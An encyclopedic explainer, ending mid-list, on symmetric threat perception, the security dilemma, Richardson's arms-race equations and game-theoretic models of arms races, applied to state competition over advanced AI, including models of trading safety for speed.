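# Symmetric threat perception and perspective-taking in AI arms races between states

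## What do symmetric threat perception and perspective-taking mean?

Symmetric threat perception is a situation in which two rivals fear each other to a similar degree or for similar reasons. For example, two states developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may each expand their programmes because they fear what the other could do with better AI, and each may describe its effort as self-defence. Perspective-taking is the deliberate attempt to work out how a situation looks to someone else. Since the 1950s, some scholars of international relations have proposed it as a way for such rivals to discover that each side's fear increases the other's.

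### Threat perception and the security dilemma

Threat perception is a state's judgement that another state is able and willing to harm it. "State" here is shorthand for the leaders and officials who make the judgement. They can observe some of a rival's capability, such as its data centres and the AI systems it releases, but they have to infer its intentions. Capability alone need not alarm them. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed after Hitler's rise. Two governments can also judge the same rival differently. Between the wars, France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did.

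Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, give two reasons why intentions are hard to read. First, weapons are ambiguous, because even a shield helps an attacker who also carries a sword. Russian and Chinese planners have viewed American missile defences this way, as something that could support an attack. Second, no government can fully know what another's leaders are thinking, and those leaders usually keep their plans secret and sometimes lie about them. A faces the same problem if B builds a computing cluster, which may be meant for medical research but could also be used to look for flaws in A's military software.

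A security dilemma arises when steps a state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. John Herz coined the term in 1950, and the historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. Jervis contrasted it with life inside a country, where putting bars on the windows alarms only burglars. States can seldom protect themselves without alarming others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies. British ministers, in turn, saw Germany's new fleet as a means of invasion.

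Booth and Wheeler use the term more narrowly. For them, the dilemma is that leaders must decide, under uncertainty, how to interpret the other side's preparations and then whether to respond with deterrence or reassurance. Once A has decided that B is a definite threat, A faces what they call a "strategic challenge" rather than a dilemma. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues more bleakly that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

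### Spirals and the deterrence model

A spiral is a sequence in which each side reads the other's defensive step as hostile and answers it with another step. Jervis traced it to two linked failures of empathy. State A's leaders do not see that their own build-up frightens state B. When B builds up in response, they reason that a peaceful B would have had nothing to fear, so B must be aggressive. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, argued this way before the Senate in 1949, when he suggested that any nation claiming the new NATO treaty was aimed at it should be reminded that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". The *Foreign Policy* article *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* criticises a later NATO video that dismisses Russian fears of the alliance as myths, on the ground that good intentions are not obvious to the other side.

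Sensible leaders can still end up in a spiral. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, since a state that cannot verify its rival's intentions has reason to arm. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception fuels, and call conflicts that come from real competition for security "tragic". Better understanding can help A and B if they have misread each other, but it will help less if they have read each other correctly and still cannot both be safe.

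The rival deterrence model holds that conflict comes from an aggressive state meeting too little resistance, so that concessions invite attack. On this view, B knows that A wants only to keep what it has, and takes A's restraint for weakness. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the two models stress that they call for opposite policies, and that choosing the wrong one often makes matters worse. Threats provoke a frightened state, while concessions encourage a greedy one. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) also distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. Awareness of the security dilemma can lead a state to mistake a greedy rival for an insecure one. Jervis noted that British leaders were inclined to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

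Some conflicts fit neither model well. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis later discussed Japan in the 1930s. Its leaders wanted control of raw materials so that they could survive a future war with the West, which is a security motive. But they wanted that control across China and Southeast Asia, and Jervis found it hard to think of anything that would have made Japan feel secure on terms that others would accept. He also warned that a state's domestic politics may influence its arming more than its rival's actions do, although governments always justify their arms by pointing to the rival.

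Game theory can model A and B as players who each either race or show restraint. The table ranks the four outcomes by A's preferences, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), following the orderings in Jervis's 1978 article. B's rankings are the same with the roles exchanged.

| Outcome | Trust dilemma (stag hunt) | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 1 | 2 |
| A races, B shows restraint | 2 | 1 |
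| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| A shows restraint, B races | 4 | 4 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, state A does better by racing whatever state B does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In a trust dilemma, A prefers restraint if it is confident enough that B will show restraint too. In a perceptual dilemma, both states prefer mutual restraint, but each believes that the other would rather have a one-sided advantage. Promises alone will seldom correct that belief, because a greedy state would make the same promises. A costly signal has a better chance because it is an action that a state with other intentions would not find worthwhile.

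### What can be symmetric about fear

A claim that two states fear each other symmetrically may mean that their fears are equally strong, that they have the same content, or that each state knows the other is afraid. Any of these can be true without the others.

Two states can feel equally threatened by each other for very different reasons. A's leaders may fear that B will use AI to attack them. B's leaders may think that A does not want war, but fear that A will rush and release a system that nobody can control.

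When the two sides' perceptions match in content, they are usually mirror images, with each side seeing itself as defensive and the other as aggressive. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner described this pattern between Americans and Soviet citizens in 1961. The two sides need not be equally alarmed. If A is well ahead, its leaders may hold this view calmly while B's leaders are close to panic. The level of alarm depends largely on how vulnerable each state feels. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear, but Austria could not because it had strong powers on its borders.

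The mirror image lasts partly because leaders find it painful to admit the harm they have done. Jervis gives the example of the 1994 nuclear agreement between the United States and North Korea. American officials complained, with good reason, that North Korea had broken it, but they did not appreciate how much the United States had also reneged.

Mutual recognition means that each side knows the other fears it. A and B lack this in a typical spiral. They are equally afraid and describe each other in the same way, but each dismisses the other's professed fear as propaganda. Mutual recognition can also exist without symmetric fears. For example, A's analysts may correctly report that B is terrified of an attack, while B's analysts correctly report that A is mildly worried about an accident. The fears then differ in both strength and content, and both governments know this.

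Recognition of a rival's fear can also be partial. A survey that Jervis cites found that by the mid-1970s, 36 per cent of US military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. Recognizing a rival's fear does not always lead a government to reassure it, because a government that relies on deterrence may be content for its rival to be afraid.

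Threat perception can be symmetric whether or not the fears are justified. Two states may be equally frightened, and equally sincere in calling themselves defensive, while only one has plans that would harm the other.

### Perspective-taking, sympathy and role reversal

Writers on the security dilemma often call perspective-taking "empathy", which can be mistaken for kindness. *The Empathic Foundations of Security Dilemma De-escalation* (Baker, 2019) uses the psychologist Ralph White's distinction between empathy and sympathy. Sympathy means feeling with others and agreeing with them, while empathy with an opponent means only "realistic understanding", which White thought possible even in conflicts too bitter for any sympathy. A's leaders can therefore understand why B's programme seems necessary to B, and still think B is wrong and oppose it.

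Baker also distinguishes this effort from the automatic empathy that neuroscientists study, such as recoiling at the sight of someone else's pain. A diplomat may sense at once that a counterpart is angry, but understanding why requires thinking about the history and politics behind the anger, including what the diplomat's own government did to cause it. Booth and Wheeler include that last element in what they call security dilemma sensibility, the ability to see that a rival may be acting out of fear and that one's own actions may have provoked that fear.

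Role reversal is a form of perspective-taking in which one imagines the two sides' positions exchanged. An official in A might ask, "If B had the lead in AI and we were behind, would B's promises satisfy us?" The exercise is quick and can show that A is asking B to accept something A would refuse. But the official may still wrongly predict what B will do, because the person they imagine in B's position has A's memories and A's confidence in its own good faith. To understand B, the official needs to know what B's leaders remember, whom they answer to and what they believe about A.

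The founders of security dilemma theory disagreed about how much perspective-taking could achieve. Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders escaping their mutual suspicion. Herz was more hopeful, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on his thought. He reasoned that the dilemma is so sharp because each side fails to grasp the other's fear, so leaders who understood this might be able to reduce the fear. Baker more modestly holds that leaders can never be certain of a rival's motives but can sometimes understand them. If B really is hostile, however, A will be more alarmed after taking B's perspective. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on American competition with China, warns that perspective-taking can amplify a conflict instead of resolving it.

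### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

What A and B fear from each other depends on how powerful they expect AI to become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with human-level cognitive abilities, and superintelligence means AI that surpasses human intelligence (Hatz, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, 2025). Some strategists worry that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep that position. Experts disagree about how far AGI would change the balance of power. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

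The belief matters even if it turns out to be wrong. Jervis argued that the fear of being exploited is what most strongly drives the security dilemma. A state can wait to see what its rival does if it could withstand being cheated, but not if it expects to lose everything. The central question in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb was whether the United States could withstand falling behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought that the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union moved ahead for a time. Supporters held that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". If A's leaders think the same about superintelligence, they have a reason to race and, in the extreme case, to consider a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

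### Is competition in AI an arms race?

Officials often describe AI as a race. According to the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy in January 2026 to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". Many scholars think "arms race" is the wrong name for what is happening.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, made the best-known case against the idea of an AI arms race. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity rather than a weapon, and that most of its benefits to a country may come from civilian uses. He then applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their rivalry. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as the historical norm, and placed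 arms races above 10 per cent. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the total. Doubling that sum in one year would have raised the whole budget by less than 1 per cent. The estimate is now old, but in a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre still put AI at about 1 per cent of the defence budget and spoke of an "adoption competition".

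Most academic work supports his view of AI as a whole. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to prefer the term "technology race", though they accept that such a race could include an arms race in military applications. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) disagree in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, arguing that arms-race dynamics are already observable as AI tested in current wars spreads to other armed forces.

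Wallace's test works well for battleships and missiles, which governments buy, but less well for AI, which private companies mostly pay for. Scharre sees private spending as another reason to drop the word "arms", because little of it goes into weapons. But A fears what B could do with its general-purpose systems, and B's military budget is a poor guide to that.

Scharre himself called the competition a security dilemma and warned that governments that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

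Fear of falling behind can drive a competition, whatever it is called, even when the rival is not competing. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes two "mistaken sprints" of this kind. American scientists pressed for an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, although Hitler had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. In the late 1950s American experts pushed for long-range missiles to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones. Such mistakes may be easier to make with AI, because software is harder for outsiders to verify than missiles. The article also cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who says that a state can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so draw its rivals into spending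 heavily to match something that does not exist.

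## How can mutual fear produce an arms race?

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also did major work on the mathematics of weather, began to write down the causes of war as equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model follows the arms levels of two countries, x and y, over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

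The left-hand side of each equation is the speed at which a country's arms are growing. As Smith (2020) explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, three things determine that speed. The term ky is the first country's reaction to the other's arms. The term −ax is fatigue, because the burden of a country's existing arms slows further building. The constant g is grievance, which does not depend on arms and is positive for a dissatisfied country and negative for a contented one. In the second country's equation, l, b and h replace k, a and g.

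Arms levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl).

Whether the two countries move towards this point or away from it depends on the sign of ab − kl. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, gives the derivation. Let X and Y be each country's distance from the balance point. The grievances then drop out, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. The solutions grow or shrink in proportion to e^(λt), where λ satisfies

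λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0.

This equation has two real roots, which add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both roots are negative and any disturbance dies away. If ab is smaller, one root is positive and the disturbance grows. The balance is therefore stable when the product of the two countries' self-restraint (ab) exceeds the product of their fears of each other (kl).

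Suppose a = b = 1, g = h = 1, and the two countries react equally strongly. If k = l = 0.5, each ends up with 2 units of arms. If k = l = 0.9, each ends up with 10. If k = l = 1.1, arms grow without limit. In all three cases, the same grievance alone would lead each country to hold 1 unit. With a reaction of 0.5, each country adds half a unit in response to the other's first unit, then a quarter in response to that half, and the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 2. With a reaction of 1.1, each response is larger than the step that provoked it, so the sum keeps growing.

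The two fears do not have to be equally strong. Suppose the first country is very nervous (k = 2) and the second is fairly calm (l = 0.4). The product is 0.8, so the arms levels still settle, at 15 and 7. If the second country becomes slightly more nervous and l rises to 0.6, the product is 1.2 and both arms levels grow without limit.

A runaway race can also start without a grievance. If k = l = 1.1 and both countries are contented, with g = h = −1, the balance point of 10 units each is unstable. The countries disarm if both start below 10, but they race if each starts with 12. Richardson suspected that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" was defensiveness, which in his model means that observers mistake a large k for a large g.

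Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. He regarded this version as a model of rivalry and the original as a model of fear. In the rivalry version, arms levels always stabilize, because a country that only wants to keep up stops when it has caught up. Since arms races do occur, he concluded that this kind of rivalry could not adequately explain them, though he thought it had some effect.

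His evidence for the original version was the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases lie close to the straight line that the equations require. But there are only four points, and Smith notes that purely domestic causes, such as a powerful arms industry, could produce the same growth.

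Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, add a delay to Richardson's model for the time governments need for intelligence work, parliamentary debate and building factories. Each country then reacts to past arms levels, and the old stability condition no longer guarantees that arms levels settle. In the example with reactions of 0.5, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 1.05 units of time. With reactions of 0.9, the maximum falls to about 0.83. With longer delays, arms levels swing up and down instead of settling. Part of this instability comes from the debatable assumption that a country is as slow to notice its own spending as its rival's.

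Nobody in Richardson's model makes a choice. He described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951) he called the whole treatment "a caricature". The countries have no beliefs about why a rival is arming, so they react the same way whether it is frightened or greedy. They also cannot pause to see whether the rival will pause too. The model does not include a decision to go to war, so an unlimited build-up could end in bankruptcy as easily as in war.

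### How much trust restraint requires

Game theory brings the choice back in. Suppose state A's payoffs are as follows, and state B's are the same with the roles exchanged.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

This is a trust dilemma, since A likes mutual restraint best. Let p be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. If A puts the chance at 60 per cent, it will race, even though it wants mutual restraint and thinks B will probably hold back.

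If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible value of p. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about B's plans would change A's decision in the first game but could not in this one.

The trust threshold, the minimum p that A needs to hold back, is L / (L + G), where L is what A loses by holding back when B races (here 2 − 0 = 2) and G is what A gains by holding back when B does too (here 4 − 3 = 1). *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) uses the same threshold. If the worst outcome falls from 0 to −20, L becomes 22 and the threshold rises to about 96 per cent. A may then start to race without having changed its opinion of B, because being wrong about B would now do more harm. This example illustrates Jervis's point about vulnerability.

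A's estimate of p depends on B's fear of A as well as B's motives. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), which tests a later model of reassurance by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, follows him in defining trust as the probability that the other side is benign, meaning that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. But a benign B may still race if it is afraid of A. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B is benign, and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a benign B trusts A enough to hold back. A hostile B would race in any case. The probability that B shows restraint is therefore 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, which is below the threshold of 2/3. So A races even though it thinks B is very likely benign, mainly because B may be too afraid of A to hold back.

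If both states know for certain that they are in a trust dilemma, the two stable outcomes are that both hold back or both race. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) points out that rational players with this knowledge should be able to agree on restraint. Jervis thought that spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. Later game theorists asked whether an arms race could start between leaders who fully understand the situation but do not know each other's motives.

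### Why a rational state may take fear for greed

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that a state can rationally become more suspicious when its rival builds arms, without any psychological bias. In his model, each state is either greedy or a security seeker. It is also either trusting or fearful, depending on its intelligence about the rival. Neither state knows the other's motives or how afraid the other is. They first decide whether to build arms, and later whether to attack. Striking first brings an advantage, without which two security seekers would have no reason to fight.

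In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, trusting security seekers hold back but fearful ones build. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies that neither side would want to abandon alone.) When state A builds, state B can therefore rule out the most reassuring possibility, that A is peaceful and unafraid, but it cannot tell whether A is greedy or frightened.

Suppose, to simplify, that B initially sees a 30 per cent chance that A is greedy, and that a greedy A would certainly build. If A then starts to build, B's conclusion about A depends on how likely B thinks it is that a peaceful A would have built out of fear.

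| Chance, in B's view, that a peaceful A would build out of fear | B's belief that A is greedy, after A builds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 32% |

The top row represents Acheson's argument that only the guilty would feel threatened by NATO. The lower rows show how much B's view of A improves once B accepts that it may look frightening to A. A's build-up still makes B slightly more suspicious than before, unless B thinks that even a peaceful A was certain to build up. Understanding A's fear can therefore slow a spiral considerably, but it doesn't remove the cause.

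A state can also reduce suspicion by not building. In this equilibrium only a trusting security seeker holds back, so a state that does so shows that it is one. Kydd found that the states most likely to hold back as a signal are weak states and those for which arms races and wars are especially costly.

### How a small chance of aggression affects everyone

In Kydd's model, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström showed that this result depends on dividing states into a few sharply separated types. When they let the willingness to arm vary continuously, they found that even a tiny chance of meeting an aggressor can make everyone arm.

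Each state in the model has a private cost of arming, c, which may include money, political trouble or a leader's moral reluctance. A state that arms alone gains μ, and a state that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses d.

| | B arms | B does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | −c | μ − c |
| A does not arm | −d | 0 |

If A's cost is below μ, it arms whatever B does. This is the committed aggressor. If its cost lies between μ and d, it arms only out of fear. When A thinks that B will arm with probability q, arming is the better choice if

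c < μ + q(d − μ).

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) works through the simplest case, in which all costs within a range are equally likely. If the range is 0 to 1, with μ = 0.1 and d = 1.1, the rule becomes c < 0.1 + q. One possible opponent in ten is a committed aggressor. A knows there is therefore at least a 10 per cent chance that B will arm, so A will arm if its own cost is below 0.2. B reasons in the same way, which raises the chance that each will arm to 20 per cent. That brings in states with costs up to 0.3, and after ten steps every type of state arms. Nine in ten of them would have held back if they had been sure that the other would.

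If the loss from being caught unarmed is smaller, the fear stops spreading. When d = 0.6, the rule is c < 0.1 + 0.5q, and the share of types that arm rises from 10 per cent to 15, then 17.5, and levels off at 20. The arithmetic matches Richardson's equations with a reaction of 0.5, where the final level was also twice the starting one. But here the reaction comes from calculating what the rival will do.

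The share of aggressors matters surprisingly little. Even if μ is 0.01, so that one type in a hundred is an aggressor, everyone arms when d is 1.1, while about 2.4 per cent arm when d is 0.6.

Baliga and Sjöström's general requirement is what they call the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the share of types whose cost is no higher than c, and assume that even the most reluctant type would rather arm than face an armed rival unarmed. If

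F(c) × d ≥ c

for every possible cost c, then all types arm in the only equilibrium, however small μ is, provided that it is above zero. The left-hand side is the loss that a state with cost c should expect from staying unarmed if every type with a lower cost arms. The condition therefore means that each type has reason to follow the types just below it, so there is no point at which the fear can stop.

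It can stop if few types have low costs. Suppose costs still run from 0 to 1 but bunch towards the high end, so that F(c) = c². With μ = 0.1 and d = 1.1, 1 per cent of types are aggressors, and there is an equilibrium in which only about 1.3 per cent of types arm. Universal arming remains an equilibrium, because any state that is certain its rival will arm will also arm.

The multiplier condition also fails when each side has a fairly precise idea of the other's costs. Fear cannot spread in this way at all if one state's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both states know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. This kind of race needs uncertainty on both sides, so openness by one state could in principle prevent it.

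In their 2011 paper, Baliga and Sjöström compare the process with Thucydides' account of the Peloponnesian War. Envoys from Corcyra urged Athens to act because Sparta was about to start a war anyway, while envoys from Corinth scolded the Spartans for waiting until Athens had grown stronger. Each city came to believe that war was imminent, and war followed. Such cases make the mechanism plausible, but they do not test the multiplier condition, because nobody can observe how willing to arm a government might have been.

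### What talk can change

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. It ought to be useless here, because a committed aggressor would make the same peaceful promises as everyone else. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the arms race would still happen if peaceful states simply announced that they were doves and the rest announced that they were hawks.

They found a more complicated arrangement that does work. It divides states into three groups by their cost of arming. "Very tough" states, which include the aggressors, have the lowest costs, followed by "fairly tough" states and then "normal" states. Very tough and normal states both say "Dove", while fairly tough states say "Hawk".

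| Messages | What happens |
|---|---|
| Both say "Dove" | Normal states stay unarmed, very tough states arm |
| Both say "Hawk" | Neither arms |
| One says "Dove", the other "Hawk" | Both arm |

Two self-declared hawks leave each other alone because a fairly tough state mainly wants to do whatever its rival does, and saying "Hawk" removes all doubt about what that will be. It also shows that the speaker is not a committed aggressor, since an aggressor would do better by posing as a dove and arming against a rival that believed it. Once the fairly tough states have identified themselves, the range of types among those that said "Dove" has a gap. Fear can no longer pass from each type to the one just above it, so normal states can risk not arming.

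Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of mutual restraint approaches certainty as committed aggressors become rarer, but aggressors must be very rare for it to come close. In the evenly spread case with d = 1.1, where everyone arms if there is no talk, solving their equations for one aggressor in a hundred gives mutual restraint about 58 per cent of the time and one state arming alone about 30 per cent of the time. With one aggressor in a thousand, mutual restraint rises to about 82 per cent.

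In any equilibrium where talk prevents some arms races, aggressors will sometimes arm against peaceful states that trusted them, because an aggressor would never admit to being one. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. The British decided that trusting Hitler was worth the risk, but he was signing treaties he did not intend to keep. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both sides may have been sincere in the 1963 test ban treaty. Talk can also fail because there is always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages.

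Acharya and Ramsay reached a more pessimistic result by changing what the states are unsure about. In their model, each state knows its own aims, but neither is quite sure whether military technology favours attack. If it does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it does not, they are in a trust dilemma. Each state gets slightly inaccurate information about which is the case. A may be certain that they are in a trust dilemma, and certain that B is certain of it too, but at some later step in the chain of "A knows that B knows that A knows", A is no longer certain. If the loss from misplaced restraint is large enough compared with the benefit of cooperating, doubt at that later step is enough to make both states arm in the only equilibrium.

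Acharya and Ramsay do not think leaders reason through such chains, and treat them as a metaphor for deep suspicion about how the other side sees things. In many versions of their model, talking beforehand changes nothing. States in Baliga and Sjöström's model can usefully tell each other how willing they are to arm, but in Acharya and Ramsay's, both states are trying to work out the same fact about the world, and each wants the other to believe that restraint is safe, whether or not it is. Yoder and Haynes object that Acharya and Ramsay allow only costless messages, so the result does not rule out reassurance through costly signals.

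### When arming makes the rival back down

All of these spirals depend on a state becoming more willing to arm when it expects its rival to arm. Economists call such choices strategic complements. Choices are strategic substitutes when one side's action makes the other less willing to take the same action.

Under the arming rule given above, c < μ + q(d − μ), the effect of fear depends on whether the loss d from being caught unarmed is larger than the gain μ from arming alone. If d is larger, the right-hand side rises with q, so the more A expects B to arm, the higher the cost A will accept to arm as well. If μ is larger, the right-hand side falls as q rises, and fear of an armed rival becomes a reason to hold back.

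Take μ = 0.6 and d = 0.1, with costs again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The rule is now c < 0.6 − 0.5q. If states expected no opposition, 60 per cent of types would arm. But a 60 per cent chance of meeting an armed rival would deter many of them, and only 30 per cent would still arm. That lower share would make arming more attractive again. Each reaction partly cancels the one before it, and the share settles at 40 per cent. The fear-driven race of the earlier examples does not start, and the arming that remains comes from the hope of an easy gain.

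The usual example of strategic substitutes is the game of chicken, in which each player wants to stand firm but would rather give way than collide. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, contrast it with the stag hunt, a game of strategic complements in which one player's aggression makes the other more aggressive. The stag hunt corresponds roughly to the spiral model, and chicken to the deterrence model. Uncertainty about the rival feeds a spiral when choices are complements, but it can keep the peace when they are substitutes, because a greedy state cannot be sure that its victim will give way. Richardson allowed for something similar in equations he published in 1939, which included an extra term for "submissiveness". He reasoned that governments build arms partly to intimidate their enemies.

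*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two states that can each move to seize part of a disputed territory. If only one moves, the other can concede or fight. If both move, they fight. The choices are complements, meaning each state is more inclined to move if it expects the other to, when fighting does fairly little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. A state that waits may then lose territory that it values more than an equal gain. Otherwise the choices are substitutes, meaning each state is less inclined to move if it expects the other to. When fighting would be ruinous, for example, a state that expects its rival to move has good reason to hold back.

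However, in Baliga and Sjöström's model, the prospect of a more damaging conflict can make conflict more likely, because each side expects the other to concede and is tempted to act aggressively. They suggest that this may explain the many provocations and proxy wars of the Cold War. For example, when Khrushchev assisted the Cuban revolution in 1960, he apparently believed that the United States would back down rather than risk a major war.

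The result also depends on the assumption that a cautious state can always avoid a fight by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that if states feared a surprise attack that left no chance to concede, heavy losses from conflict and a large first-mover advantage could make their choices complements again.

Outsiders can affect the two kinds of conflict in opposite ways. In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that when choices are complements, extremists can set off a fear spiral by sending hawkish messages, because a state that expects its rival to be alarmed has reason to be alarmed itself. They give the example of Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada. When choices are substitutes, extremists cannot do this, but pacifists can prevent a conflict by persuading one side to back down.

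## What do game-theoretic models of an AI race show?

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

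The teams choose their safety levels under three conditions, which differ in what the teams know about capability. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
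| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in this example extra teams make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also adds to the danger. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, expects to win a two-team race half the time, and any cut in safety puts those wins at risk. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak.

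When capabilities are public, even strong teams take risks if they are close in capability. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and e = 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2. It would do so, because winning at that level is worth almost 0.2 to it and losing is worth nothing. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With e = 0.5, losing is less bad for the second team, so the leader can stay secure with a safety level of 0.6. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

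A race is sometimes safer when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when they are private.

The model also treats the slightest lead as decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* by letting luck affect who wins. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. At m = 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 65 per cent of the time, and at m = 20 it wins 88 per cent of the time. With public information, states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety if they discover they are close. In the case that the paper plots, the cuts to safety outweigh the reduced competition only when m is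 above about 6. Below that, two states are safer if each can see how capable the other is.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate both effects with the Cold War. Before 1957 the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American one. He raised that priority after Sputnik showed how close the race was. The missile gap was the opposite case. Khrushchev's boast that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" spurred on the American missile programme, which was already ahead. Accurate public information would have sped up the first race and slowed the second. Because these cases were fitted to the model in hindsight, they are illustrations of it and not tests.

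Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a lead becomes more decisive as researchers learn what a technology requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. If AI follows the same pattern, openness about capabilities would be safest early on and would become riskier as the route to superintelligence becomes clearer.

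### Pausing or racing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two states each choose once between pausing, with a safety level of 1, and racing, with a safety level of 0.85. Racing therefore carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control if the racing state wins. Four variables determine what each state should do:

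- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. At C = 2, it is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. The higher it is, the less a lead helps.

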